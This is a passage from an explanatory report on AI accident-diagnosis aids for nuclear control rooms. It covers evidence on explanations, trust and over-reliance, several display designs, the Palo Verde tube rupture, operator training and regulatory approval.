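In the second experiment, operators' awareness rose when messages included both what had failed and why, but not when messages included only what had failed. This is the best evidence from a nuclear simulator that giving reasons can help, although the reasons were about faulty equipment, not how a classifier works.

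A diagnostic aid would leave the crew in charge of the plant, as the local automation does, but it would cover the whole plant and probably have its own display, like the automated procedures. In the third experiment, operators with the extra displays also checked other plant information less often, so the displays may have distracted them from the plant. This is only one possible reason for the different results, because the experiments also differed in the task and the layout of the displays. A designer could reduce the risk of distraction by marking the important readings on the normal plant displays instead of listing them on a separate screen.

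Experts in other fields have also benefited from transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the decisions of an automatic collision avoidance system. The navigators understood the situation better when they saw more information about the system, and their workload did not rise. Much of the evidence on transparency comes from studies with students, whose results may not apply to experts. Twelve of the 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* used people who were not experts in the task, and only Skraaning and Jamieson's of the 17 concerned nuclear power.

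Explanations can also give people a false sense of understanding. In a second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They followed correct AI predictions with written explanations more readily than those with other explanations, especially when dermatologists had rated the written explanations as poor. Participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, and such explanations contain little that a reader could recognise as wrong.

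### Trust that does not follow accuracy

If trust is calibrated, people trust an accurate system more than an inaccurate one. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 people who diagnosed anomalies with an AI system's help. The study assigned each participant a system with high, medium or low accuracy. Each participant used that system in one session with explanations and one without.

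Participants performed better with explanations and reported more trust, better situation awareness and more confidence in their answers. The system's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust.

The experiment was much better at detecting the effect of explanations than the effect of accuracy, so this result may be less alarming than it looks. Each participant worked both with and without explanations, so Dutta and colleagues could compare the same person's responses in both conditions. To study accuracy, they had to compare different groups of about ten people, and some people trust machines more than others to begin with. No participant used two systems of different accuracy, so nobody could notice that theirs was unusually bad. Operators in a plant would be in the same position, since they would have only one diagnostic aid.

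Explanations do not always raise trust. In Ewals and colleagues' experiment, trust fell significantly among the radiologists who received explanations, although the researchers had expected it to rise. They suggest that the nodule characteristics given as explanations did not consistently support the AI's estimates of cancer risk. The participants did not know that two expert radiologists, rather than the model, had written these characteristics. The explanations were therefore plausible descriptions of the nodules but did not show how the model reached its estimates.

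The fall in trust may have been an improvement. When the AI called a nodule malignant, it was right only 25 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on its confidence level. A radiologist who had expected more and then lost some trust probably judged the AI more accurately as a result. A developer who measured success by trust would have counted this as a failure.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue that trust in nuclear plant automation has many bases unrelated to how much information a system discloses. They also examined experiments on a leading model of transparency, which the US military developed for people working with autonomous machines. Trust increased convincingly in some of these experiments, but in others it increased only in part of the data.

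### How more trust can mean more errors

An operator can mistakenly accept incorrect advice from a diagnostic aid or reject correct advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* calls these mistakes "misuse" and "disuse", while many researchers call them over-reliance and under-reliance.

The next table shows three invented crews that each receive 100 diagnoses, 90 of them right. A crew that rejects a wrong diagnosis is assumed to find the right one itself, and a crew that rejects a right diagnosis is assumed to settle on a wrong one.

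| | Cautious crew | More trusting crew | More discerning crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses followed | 87 | 89 | 89 |
| Right diagnoses rejected | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Total followed | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| Errors | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The trusting crew follows the aid more often than the cautious crew and makes three more errors. The discerning crew follows the aid exactly as often as the cautious crew but makes a third as many errors. If an experiment measured only how often crews followed the aid, the trusting crew would score highest and the other two would score the same.

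In general, let a be the share of diagnoses that are right, r the share of right diagnoses that the crew follows, and w the share of wrong diagnoses that it follows. Then:

error rate = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

More trust usually raises both r and w. It reduces errors only if:

a × rise in r > (1 − a) × rise in w

With an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, each extra percentage point of r makes up for nine points of w. A very sceptical crew can therefore benefit from more trust. For example, a crew that rejected 30 of the 90 right diagnoses would make fewer errors if it followed every diagnosis. The cautious crew in the table already follows nearly all the right diagnoses, so more trust could cause far more errors than it prevents.

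Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public provides real figures of this kind. Each participant judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had seen the AI's advice:

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
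| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging it. Written explanations still gave the best average result, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, they improved results by 4.8 points on the ten images where the AI was right and worsened them by 6.5 points on the two where it was wrong. They would be worse overall than the bare prediction if an error caused by wrong advice did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as an error that right advice prevents.

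That ratio is plausible for a reactor. A crew that rejects a correct diagnosis goes back to its procedures, which will probably lead it to the right guideline a few minutes later, but a crew that follows a wrong diagnosis may stop safety injection during a LOCA. The two kinds of error therefore shouldn't count equally, just as different actions need different levels of confidence.

The 153 doctors were much harder to mislead. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them. But the difficulty of the task may explain part of this resilience. Unaided, the doctors got only about one image in nine right, and a doctor who is already wrong can't lose accuracy by accepting another wrong answer. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same images, which supports the idea that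 expertise matters. Expertise didn't always protect the doctors, though. When they saw the AI's advice with a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

Licensed operators have far more training in their task than the public has in recognising melanoma, so the doctors are the better comparison. But a doctor looking at a photograph isn't facing alarms or an accident that nobody on the crew has seen before.

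Explanations may lead people to follow an AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. A language model, GPT-4o, supplied predictions that were right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. An exploratory analysis suggests that the more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

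Other research is more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation. It also made them faster, more aware of the situation and more dependent on the automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency helped novices who managed uninhabited vehicles with an automated adviser, although information about the adviser's confidence did not. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on fixed levels of transparency as showing that more transparency usually helps people use automation accurately, but can also bias them towards agreeing with it.

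These results may differ because participants could check some explanations but not others. In many vehicle experiments, participants compared a proposed plan with known requirements, such as how fast a vehicle could reach its target or how much fuel it would need, so they could see when an explanation gave a wrong fuel figure. Marusich and colleagues' participants might be told that a student's parents had little education, but they could not use that to establish whether the student passed. A control room diagnosis is more like the vehicle task if the explanation names readings that the crew can verify.

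### Explanations when time is short

Reading an explanation takes time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took 1.9 times as long with the important features highlighted as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of their importance and 4.0 times as long with a text about them. Relevance scores on a control room display would probably look much like the bar chart.

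Those decisions were far simpler than diagnosing an accident, so the ratios may not apply to a crew. But longer checking could cancel the time the aid saves. In the earlier example, a crew needs ten minutes to diagnose an accident alone and three minutes to check an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, so its average time with the aid is four minutes. If reading the explanation doubled the checking time, the average would rise to seven minutes. If it quadrupled the checking time, the average would be 13 minutes, and the crew would be faster without the aid.

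People also read an AI's explanation more carefully when they disagree with the AI. In the same experiment, they spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first. At Three Mile Island, a classifier that reported a LOCA would have contradicted the operators, so they might have looked closely at its reasons. Operators would be less likely to look closely if they and the classifier made the same mistake, as they might in an unusual accident.

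Time pressure makes people rely on an aid more, but its effect on errors is less clear. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but they replaced correct estimates with wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7 per cent. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

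*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* similarly reports that people followed an automated system more when they had less time, and that this improved their overall accuracy. They did not accept significantly more of the system's mistakes, but the experiment contained too few mistakes to rule out an increase. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), over-reliance rose slightly under time pressure when people saw the AI's recommendation only after thinking about the problem themselves.

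More time to think does not necessarily stop people from accepting wrong diagnoses. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people deliberated longer when more depended on their decisions, yet tended to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations. The difference was only a trend, but it suggests that careful people may use the extra time to convince themselves that the AI is right. Operators have more reason than most people to avoid being the one who overruled a correct diagnosis.

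Experiments also disagree about whether explanations help in fast-moving situations. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, transparency did not affect any measure of performance in a demanding task where the situation kept changing. In van de Merwe and colleagues' study, navigators took longer to understand the collision avoidance system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution in time-critical work.

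The strongest result on the other side comes from a second experiment on AI anomaly diagnosis. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) gave participants simulated spacecraft faults, some with a clear diagnosis and some with an uncertain one. The basic explanations described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, while the advanced ones gave numbers and detailed justifications. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations helped them most in those cases. Because the two kinds of explanation differed in both the numbers and the justifications, the experiment can't show which helped. A reactor crew also faces an uncertain diagnosis early in an accident, when the readings may fit both a small LOCA and a tube rupture.

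### Nuclear papers that assume trust

Several papers on nuclear diagnosis present explanations as a way to earn operators' trust, but their evidence comes from tests of models. None of the tests in Shin and Lee's work on detecting misdiagnoses, Najar and Wang's comparison of accident classifiers, or Shin, Kang and colleagues' work on filtered explanations measured trust or reliance.

Yamani and colleagues also tested no operators; their work is a preliminary literature review. They sorted 41 papers by what influences trust: 21 were on the system's trustworthiness, 9 on its performance, 6 on perceived risk and 5 on the operator's skill. They found that perceived risk can raise or lower trust depending on the context, and that nobody had studied how the risks of a nuclear plant affect trust in language models. The team has begun experiments on how colour-coding a language model's answers affects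 users' behaviour, trust and eye movements.

Yamani and colleagues want operators' trust to be calibrated, but they also hope it will lead to wide adoption of AI. These aims can conflict. If a model is unreliable for steam line breaks, a good explanation should make operators less willing to follow it in those accidents, which improves safety but hinders adoption.

### Grounds for contesting a diagnosis

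Someone who accepts all these objections can still defend explanations on the grounds that operators are responsible for what they do with a diagnosis, so they need some basis for disputing it. On this view, an explanation has to give an operator who suspects a mistake something to check and something to tell the rest of the crew, but it doesn't have to raise trust.

Suppose a classifier reports a tube rupture and an operator remembers that the steam-side radiation monitor gave a false reading the week before. If the display shows only "steam generator tube rupture, 92 per cent", the operator can't tell whether the diagnosis depends on that monitor. If it shows that the diagnosis depends mainly on the monitor, the operator can tell the shift supervisor why the crew should wait for a sample from the steam generator. If it shows that the level in one steam generator is also rising, the operator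 has a reason to accept the diagnosis despite doubting the monitor.

Some of the medical evidence supports this view. Xu and colleagues think that people without medical training used the explanation to form an opinion, while doctors used it to check one they already had. Written explanations did not make the doctors more accurate than other kinds of advice, but the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 versus 0.08). This benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work with air traffic controllers, who found explanations most useful when they disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When they agreed with the AI, explanations were often unnecessary and could add to their mental load.

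Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe give two further reasons for explaining automation in nuclear plants. Operators must be able to understand and predict what it does, and after a failure the plant's owner and the regulator must be able to find out what went wrong. Skraaning and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Its developers designed an automatic flight control function, MCAS, to work without the pilots noticing. In two crashes, MCAS reacted to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots did not regain control.

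The 737 MAX case is a strong argument for telling operators that an automated function exists, what it does and which sensors it uses. They can learn this before an accident, when they have time to ask questions. In a study by Ewals and colleagues, radiologists understood an AI system significantly better after a short tutorial on its abilities and typical mistakes. The case for displaying relevance scores during an accident is weaker, because it depends on the crew having time to use the scores and on the scores faithfully reflecting what the model relied on.

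To test the argument, researchers would have to give crews both right and wrong diagnoses, with and without explanations, and measure how often crews accept each kind. If explanations help crews contest a diagnosis, they should accept fewer wrong diagnoses and about as many right ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public, accuracy changed as if people had accepted more of both. Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with licensed crews didn't include an aid that diagnosed accidents, so they don't show which pattern nuclear operators would follow.

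## Showing the diagnosis and its reasons in time to be used

An operator can contest a diagnosis only if the evidence for and against it is available while there is still time to act. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, argue that most research focuses on the model's answer and pays little attention to how operators receive it. Their design, presented in July 2026, shows the diagnosis, its reasons and the means of checking it on one screen. It is intended for abnormal events, not emergencies.

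### Seven panels on one screen

Cho and Lee took the four stages of ATHEANA and listed the errors that operators might make at each, along with information that could prevent them. An operator who might miss an alarm among many others needs to see which procedure's entry conditions the plant now meets. One who might confuse two causes needs a diagnosis with reasons, and one who might misjudge the available time needs a forecast. The screen has seven areas:

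| Panel | Operator's question | Visible without a click | After a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant navigation bar | Is something wrong? | Time, operating mode, and a button that lights up when the model detects an abnormal event | The diagnosis screen |
| Support navigation bar | Am I diagnosing or responding? | Buttons for the two tasks | The response screen |
| Diagnosis | What is most likely happening? | Name of the top diagnosis and number of its procedure | Other candidates with confidence scores; the procedure itself |
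| Trip margin | How long until the reactor trips? | Predicted time, coloured by urgency | The readings that could cause a trip, and how close each is to its limit |
| Contributing systems | Where in the plant is the evidence? | Plant diagram with systems in red, orange or yellow | Readings from a chosen system |
| Verification | Do the entry conditions and the sensors support the diagnosis? | Each entry condition as true or false; faulty sensors, if there are any | The values and set points behind each condition |
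| Detail | What are the readings doing? | Nothing until the operator selects an item | Current values and trend graphs |

The colours on the plant diagram come from relevance scores. In the worked example from Cho and Lee's slides, the model diagnoses a rising water level in the condenser hotwell, the tank that collects condensed steam.

An operator needs the alarm, the top diagnosis and the entry conditions to notice the event and form an initial understanding of it. Trends, individual readings and rival candidates help the operator check that understanding. They appear only on request because showing everything at once would make the first group hard to find. The detail panel shares the screen with the other panels, so the operator can still see the diagnosis while examining a graph.

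The layout has two weaknesses. Cho and Lee describe it as offering several candidate diagnoses, but the operator at first sees only one, without a confidence score. The reading order also puts verification last, after the diagnosis, its urgency and its location. By then, an operator may have accepted the diagnosis and be looking for evidence to confirm it.

Operators can partly make up for this by selecting another candidate. The other panels change to match it, so a crew can test a rival explanation in seconds. The value of this test depends on the method behind the coloured diagram. The slides cite work by Shin, Kang and colleagues, whose filter produces a physically consistent account of whichever event it receives. If the diagram uses that filter, a wrong candidate could look as convincing as the right one, and the entry conditions would be the better test.

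Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators, so their statement that the design reduces mental load is an expectation. They plan to connect the display to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

### Two earlier designs

The same laboratory had taken a different approach four years earlier. Kang and Lee proposed a version of EGIS for the first steps of an emergency, which checks all the relevant readings at once so the crew doesn't have to. The diagnosis appears on a button, which stays inactive until the model has finished. Pressing the button opens the matching emergency procedure.

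Kang and Lee ran four simulated LOCAs, three of them with an additional fault, and counted the checks left for the operator. The written procedure required 71 checks, not counting its diagnostic steps. EGIS left none in two runs, one in another and three in the remaining run. No operators took part, so the count measures how much work the software removes, not how much faster a crew becomes. Kang and Lee acknowledge that the 71 checks also help operators understand the state of the plant. A crew that has made none of them has seen few of the readings that could contradict a wrong diagnosis.

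*Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents AIDAA, a prototype built on the Compact Nuclear Simulator. Its design is closer to Cho and Lee's. AIDAA lists several candidate procedures together, each with its confidence score, the number of entry conditions met and a mark if the procedure includes urgent actions. A click opens a window with the SHAP contributions. Another display forecasts the readings that could trip the reactor, over the next two minutes and the next two hours.

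AIDAA also helps with events that fit no procedure. Choi and colleagues note that operators normally match symptoms to a procedure, but if none fits, they search the plant system by system until they find the fault. To guide this search, AIDAA lists the systems most likely to be at fault, with the number of alarms in each, and suggests actions to restore them. A trained model produces this list too, so it could also be wrong in an unfamiliar event, but knowing roughly where to look helps a crew more than being given the wrong accident type with high confidence.

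| | EGIS, first emergency steps | AIDAA | Cho and Lee's display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Emergencies | Abnormal events | Abnormal events |
| Diagnoses visible at first | One | Several | One |
| Confidence scores | Not part of the described display | Beside each candidate | After a click |
| Reasons for the diagnosis | None; explains the effects of failed equipment | After a click | Systems at once, readings after a click |
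| Entry conditions | Not displayed for the diagnosis | Number met | Each one true or false |
| If no procedure fits | Relies on later procedures to repeat the safety tasks | Suspect systems and recovery actions | Not described |
| Test with operators | None of this version | None reported | Future work |

A list showing which conditions are met is more useful than a count, because "three of four met" could mean either that a minor sign is late or that the only sign distinguishing two accidents is missing.

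### One tube rupture, two diagnoses

Such a display might also help in an emergency such as a tube rupture, but Cho and Lee did not design theirs for this, so some panels would have to show different information. The entry conditions panel would show those of the emergency guidelines. The trip margin panel, which means nothing after a trip, could instead show the time until the damaged steam generator fills with water.

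In the first phase of the Halden experiments, described in an NRC report, 14 licensed crews dealt with two versions of a tube rupture without AI. In the plain version, the crews took between 10 and 21 minutes to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator, with a median of 15. In the masked version, a steam line broke at almost the same time and the crews had no working radiation readings on the steam side. They took between 20 and 45 minutes, with a median of about 26.

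Both columns of the next table show a tube break in steam generator B. In the right column, the steam-side radiation monitor is also stuck at its normal value, which misleads the model. The scores are invented.

| Minutes after the break | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The crew trips the reactor and starts E-0 | The same |
| 3 | Display: tube rupture in B, 0.93 | Display: small LOCA, 0.70. Behind a click: tube rupture, 0.25 |
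| 4 | Conditions for E-3: steam-side radiation true | Conditions for E-1: containment radiation, pressure and sump level all false |
| 5 to 8 | The crew completes its immediate actions and looks at the level trends | The crew completes its immediate actions and asks why the containment is normal |
| 8 | The crew switches to E-3 | The crew stays in E-0 |
| 13 to 14 | The crew has isolated B | The level in B is clearly rising away from the others; the crew switches to E-3 |
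| 20 | – | The crew has isolated B |

In the plain Halden runs, the right diagnosis saves only about two minutes compared with the median crew. All 14 crews recognised the rupture at the first radiation check, so a display could have added little. The potential gain is larger in the masked runs, where the radiation signal was missing. Crews in those runs took almost 21 minutes on average to get from the start of E-0 to E-3, although the level in the damaged steam generator was clearly diverging after 11 or 12 minutes. A model that recognised the rupture from the level, and a display that showed the crew the trend, might have saved most of the difference.

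In the run with the wrong diagnosis, the entry conditions give the first warning, about a minute after the diagnosis appears. This warning is inconclusive because a small LOCA raises the containment readings slowly, so the crew can reasonably think it is too early to see a rise. About ten minutes later, the level trend confirms that the diagnosis is wrong. The sensor check may not help. A monitor stuck at its normal value appears to be working until other readings show that it should have moved, and Cho and Lee's panel lists sensors only when it finds a fault. An empty panel could therefore mean either that the sensors are working or that the software hasn't yet detected the faulty one.

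The crew could also check a different radiation monitor by reopening the line that bleeds water from the steam generators past it, but this takes time too. After a real tube rupture at Palo Verde in Arizona in 1993, the monitors on those lines alarmed about nine minutes after the crew reopened them, according to the NRC's inspection team. A crew that reopened the line at minute 5 would have its answer at about minute 14, no sooner than it would from the level trend.

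All this assumes that the crew stays in E-0. If it followed the display straight into E-1, it would leave E-0 before reaching the check of steam generator levels. Nobody has measured how long a crew would then take to recover. The masked Halden runs suggest that it could take a long time. One crew saw the level rising and attributed it to a feedwater fault, and for at least four crews the level gauge had reached the top of its scale by the time they isolated the steam generator. Those crews had no wrong diagnosis on a screen to support their first explanation, but they also had to deal with a steam line break.

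### An alarm that had already cleared

Palo Verde also showed that a true-or-false check can miss an alarm that has already cleared. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993) reports that the tube broke at 4:34 a.m. and a radiation monitor on the steam line alarmed almost at once. It was probably detecting nitrogen-16, a short-lived radioactive substance that forms in the coolant only while the reactor runs. The crew tripped the reactor, and the alarm cleared. When the operators reached the question about radiation alarms in their diagnostic flowchart, the correct answer was therefore no. They went through the flowchart twice and missed the rupture both times. They isolated the steam generator 2 hours and 53 minutes after the tube broke.

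An entry condition panel that evaluated only current readings would have displayed the same "false". It could avoid this by keeping a record of alarms that have cleared and marking a condition "unknown" when the monitor has nothing to measure. The second change would also have helped at Halden, where few if any of the crews in the masked runs considered that closed steam lines would keep radiation from reaching the monitors. After the event, Palo Verde changed its flowchart so that operators check whether the monitors were rising or had alarmed recently.

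A better display might not have saved much time at Palo Verde, however, because most of the operators already suspected a tube rupture. They told the NRC's inspectors that they did not feel able to skip ahead to the tube rupture procedure because they could have made things worse if they were wrong. Two monitors alarmed about five minutes after the operators had passed the relevant step in the recovery procedure, but the rules did not allow them to go back. Managers also chose to change shifts before isolating the steam generator. An AI diagnosis would have matched what the operators already thought, but they would have faced the same obstacle in the procedures. For a plant to benefit from an AI diagnosis, its procedures would have to state what a crew may do when the display and the flowchart disagree, such as repeat the diagnostic steps.

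### What to show without being asked

The argument for displaying a single diagnosis is that a crew has little attention to spare in the first minutes of an accident, and a list of five candidates would leave them to work out which is right. But early readings often fit more than one accident, which is a reason to display several. A single diagnosis may also narrow the crew's search, as it did for the operators who used DISKET, and they would then be less likely to look at a reading that contradicts it.

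Cho and Lee's compromise, which hides the alternative diagnoses until an operator clicks, works for a crew that has doubts but gives a confident crew no reason to look. In the run with the wrong diagnosis, the hidden score for tube rupture was 0.25. If that score is calibrated, it is high enough to justify a low-risk precaution such as sampling the steam generators, for which the threshold in the earlier example was 0.2. But the crew would not know that tube rupture was on the list. A designer could have the display open the list automatically whenever an alternative's score passes the threshold for some useful precaution, and keep it closed otherwise.

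A similar rule could apply to reasons. AIDAA hides them until the operator asks, which fits the finding that air traffic controllers found explanations most useful when they disagreed with the AI. But an operator has to suspect a mistake before asking, and the coloured systems that Cho and Lee keep in view all support the diagnosis. There is more reason to keep evidence against the diagnosis permanently on display. In the example, the three false containment conditions would appear directly beside "small LOCA" instead of in a panel that the operator reads last.

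### Whether the crew or the model goes first

Operators may anchor on the model's diagnosis if they see it before forming their own, but if they see it afterwards, they may defend their own diagnosis or pay less attention to the model's. The best evidence on the order comes from a task very unlike control-room work. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, members of the public solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens, with an AI recommendation shown either before or after they made their own decision. In the larger of the two experiments, with 316 people, those under time pressure were faster when the recommendation came first, but they also accepted more wrong recommendations. The researchers did not find this difference without time pressure.

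Withholding the diagnosis until the operators have committed themselves would protect them from some of the model's mistakes, but a crew with 16 minutes to spare would lose part of the time that the model is supposed to save. EGIS delays the diagnosis for another reason. In the runs where equipment had failed, the diagnosis came only after the required tasks, so the crew secured the plant before learning the accident type. This avoids unstable early guesses, and the delay does little harm as long as the first tasks are the same for every accident.

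Unlike a person solving a puzzle alone, a control room crew could get a second diagnosis. The shift technical advisor, who already has an independent role, could make it without looking at the display while the rest of the crew uses it. The crew would know at once that it needed to check if the two diagnoses differed. Matching diagnoses would give it better grounds to proceed, though both could still rest on the same faulty sensor. None of the three designs includes this second diagnosis, and the crew may need the advisor for other work.

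### Practising with a model that is wrong

*Nuclear facilities* (2025), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for operator support systems, recommends that training cover a system's limitations, the ways it can fail and how to recover. For a classifier, operators would need to know which accidents it can identify, which sensors it relies on most and which accidents it tends to confuse. A crew that knew the model relied on steam-side radiation would have a specific reason to doubt a diagnosis of "small LOCA" when containment readings stayed normal.

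Classroom knowledge may not be enough. At Palo Verde, the training simulator always produced a radiation alarm within two or three minutes of a tube rupture, and the NRC's team concluded that this had taught the operators to expect one. A simulator in which the model is always right would likewise teach operators to expect correct diagnoses. Trainers could include runs with a stuck sensor or an accident missing from the model's list, and let the crew discover the model's mistake by checking. They would have to keep such runs fairly rare, or operators would learn to distrust a model that is usually right.

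Practice could also show which operators need it most. In both puzzle experiments, how often people accepted wrong advice in the first half predicted how often they did so in the second. In the smaller experiment, people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. If operators are similar, habits from hurried simulator sessions could carry over into calmer events, and a trainer could spot an operator who accepts advice too readily before they do so in the plant.

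Under the IEC standard, designers should also show that operators can still finish a safety task in time, using the ordinary displays, if the support system fails. A wrong diagnosis is harder to handle than a blank screen because the crew first has to notice the error. The Halden researchers expected crews to isolate the steam generator within 25 minutes in the masked version, and half the crews took longer. The crew in the example questioned the wrong diagnosis as soon as the entry conditions were shown as false, and finished with five minutes to spare.

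## Approval by regulators and present use in plants

Before a crew may use a display like Cho and Lee's in an accident, the plant's owner must establish which class of equipment it belongs to. The class largely determines how much the owner must prove about the display.

### Safety equipment or advice

US rules treat equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it in an accident to shut the reactor down, keep the coolant in or limit the release of radiation. Such equipment, which includes the system that trips the reactor, has to keep working after any single failure, and its builders must document every step from the first requirement to the finished software. An advisory aid is exempt from most of these requirements if the plant would be safe without it. The owner still has to show that the aid can't disturb the safety equipment, for example by letting data flow from the protection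 system to the aid but not in the other direction.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to install a safety parameter display system, which shows the crew the most important readings in one place. The NRC did not hold this display to the standards for safety equipment, but it did require isolation from the safety systems and training both with and without the display. An accident classifier could enter the control room on similar terms, although the precedent is limited because a classifier supplies the conclusion that a parameter display leaves to the crew.

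"Advisory" therefore describes the aid's role on paper. If the crew stops checking its diagnoses, the aid in effect chooses the emergency procedure.

A joint paper by three national regulators makes a similar distinction. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI decides by itself:

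| | People decide with the AI's help | The AI decides, with or without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure hardly affects safety | Region 1: most freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time for people to catch a fault |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: people can verify the output first, and must do so thoroughly | Region 4: people may have no time to verify, so the AI must work or something sturdier must make up for its failure |

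Accident diagnosis appears to fall in region 3, but the boundary between regions 3 and 4 depends on whether people can check the output in a reasonable time. The same classifier could be well within region 3 when the crew has 40 minutes for diagnosis and close to region 4 when it has five minutes.

An American owner must also work out whether it needs prior approval. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 allows a plant change without it unless the change meets one of several criteria, such as creating the possibility of a malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed. In November 2026, the NRC published draft revisions to its guidance on digital upgrades. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that seemed to bar owners from using this route for digital changes to the reactor protection system. The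 draft concerns digital equipment in general. An owner who wanted to install a classifier without prior approval would still have to argue that a confident wrong diagnosis is not a new kind of malfunction, which looks difficult.

### Crews, software and updates

Under NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human factors, the design process ends with a test called integrated system validation. Crews who had no part in the design respond to accidents in a full-scope simulator. The designers set the pass criteria beforehand, such as a time limit for isolating a damaged steam generator. The scenarios include failed instruments and displays, and for a diagnostic aid they would also have to include wrong diagnoses.

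Validation is easier than the crew experiments that nobody has yet done, because it only has to show that crews meet the pass mark, not that they do better with the aid than without it. It therefore also proves less. Even if ten out of ten crews pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

For software assurance, the three regulators suggest starting from existing standards such as IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2, which deal with conventional software. An assessor can trace a line of ordinary code back to a written requirement, but can't do this for an individual weight in a neural network. The diagnosis can also be wrong even when the code that runs the network has no errors. Assessors therefore have to direct much of their scrutiny to the training data, checking which simulator produced the runs, which accidents they leave out,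 and whether the test runs were really separate from the training runs. ExecutiveGov's *Data Integrity Key to AI Systems in Nuclear Industry, Regulatory Agencies Say* highlights the joint paper's guidance on curating, validating and governing data throughout its life. Nuclear Engineering International lists gaps in the NRC's guides when they are applied to AI, including extra testing before operation and periodic testing and monitoring afterwards.

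According to the joint paper, plants that install the same model share its blind spots, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The regulators also state in the paper that they prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. The sorting in E-0 is already a short list of checks on pressure, radiation and water level that a few lines of ordinary code could carry out, so an owner would have to show that a network catches something those checks miss, such as a tube rupture with no radiation signal.

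Approval also covers only one version of the model. New steam generators or recalibrated sensors change the readings, so developers will want to retrain the network, but an update that improves overall accuracy can still misdiagnose accidents that the old version got right. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 1,000 test accidents wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, but the old version diagnosed 12 of those 20 correctly. The crew now faces 12 errors it has not seen in training. An owner can control this risk by freezing the weights between updates, repeating the whole test set for each new version, and retraining the crew on whatever has changed. The three regulators similarly expect owners to maintain a model under a process for changes and notifications that is fixed in advance.

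### What regulators say about explanation and responsibility

The NRC reviewed its existing regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, although some areas needed clarification. It still held this position in November 2026. Its website now calls the technology "super intelligence", a change only of name that the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes to an executive order of September 2026. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the agency was considering more concise requirements for AI.

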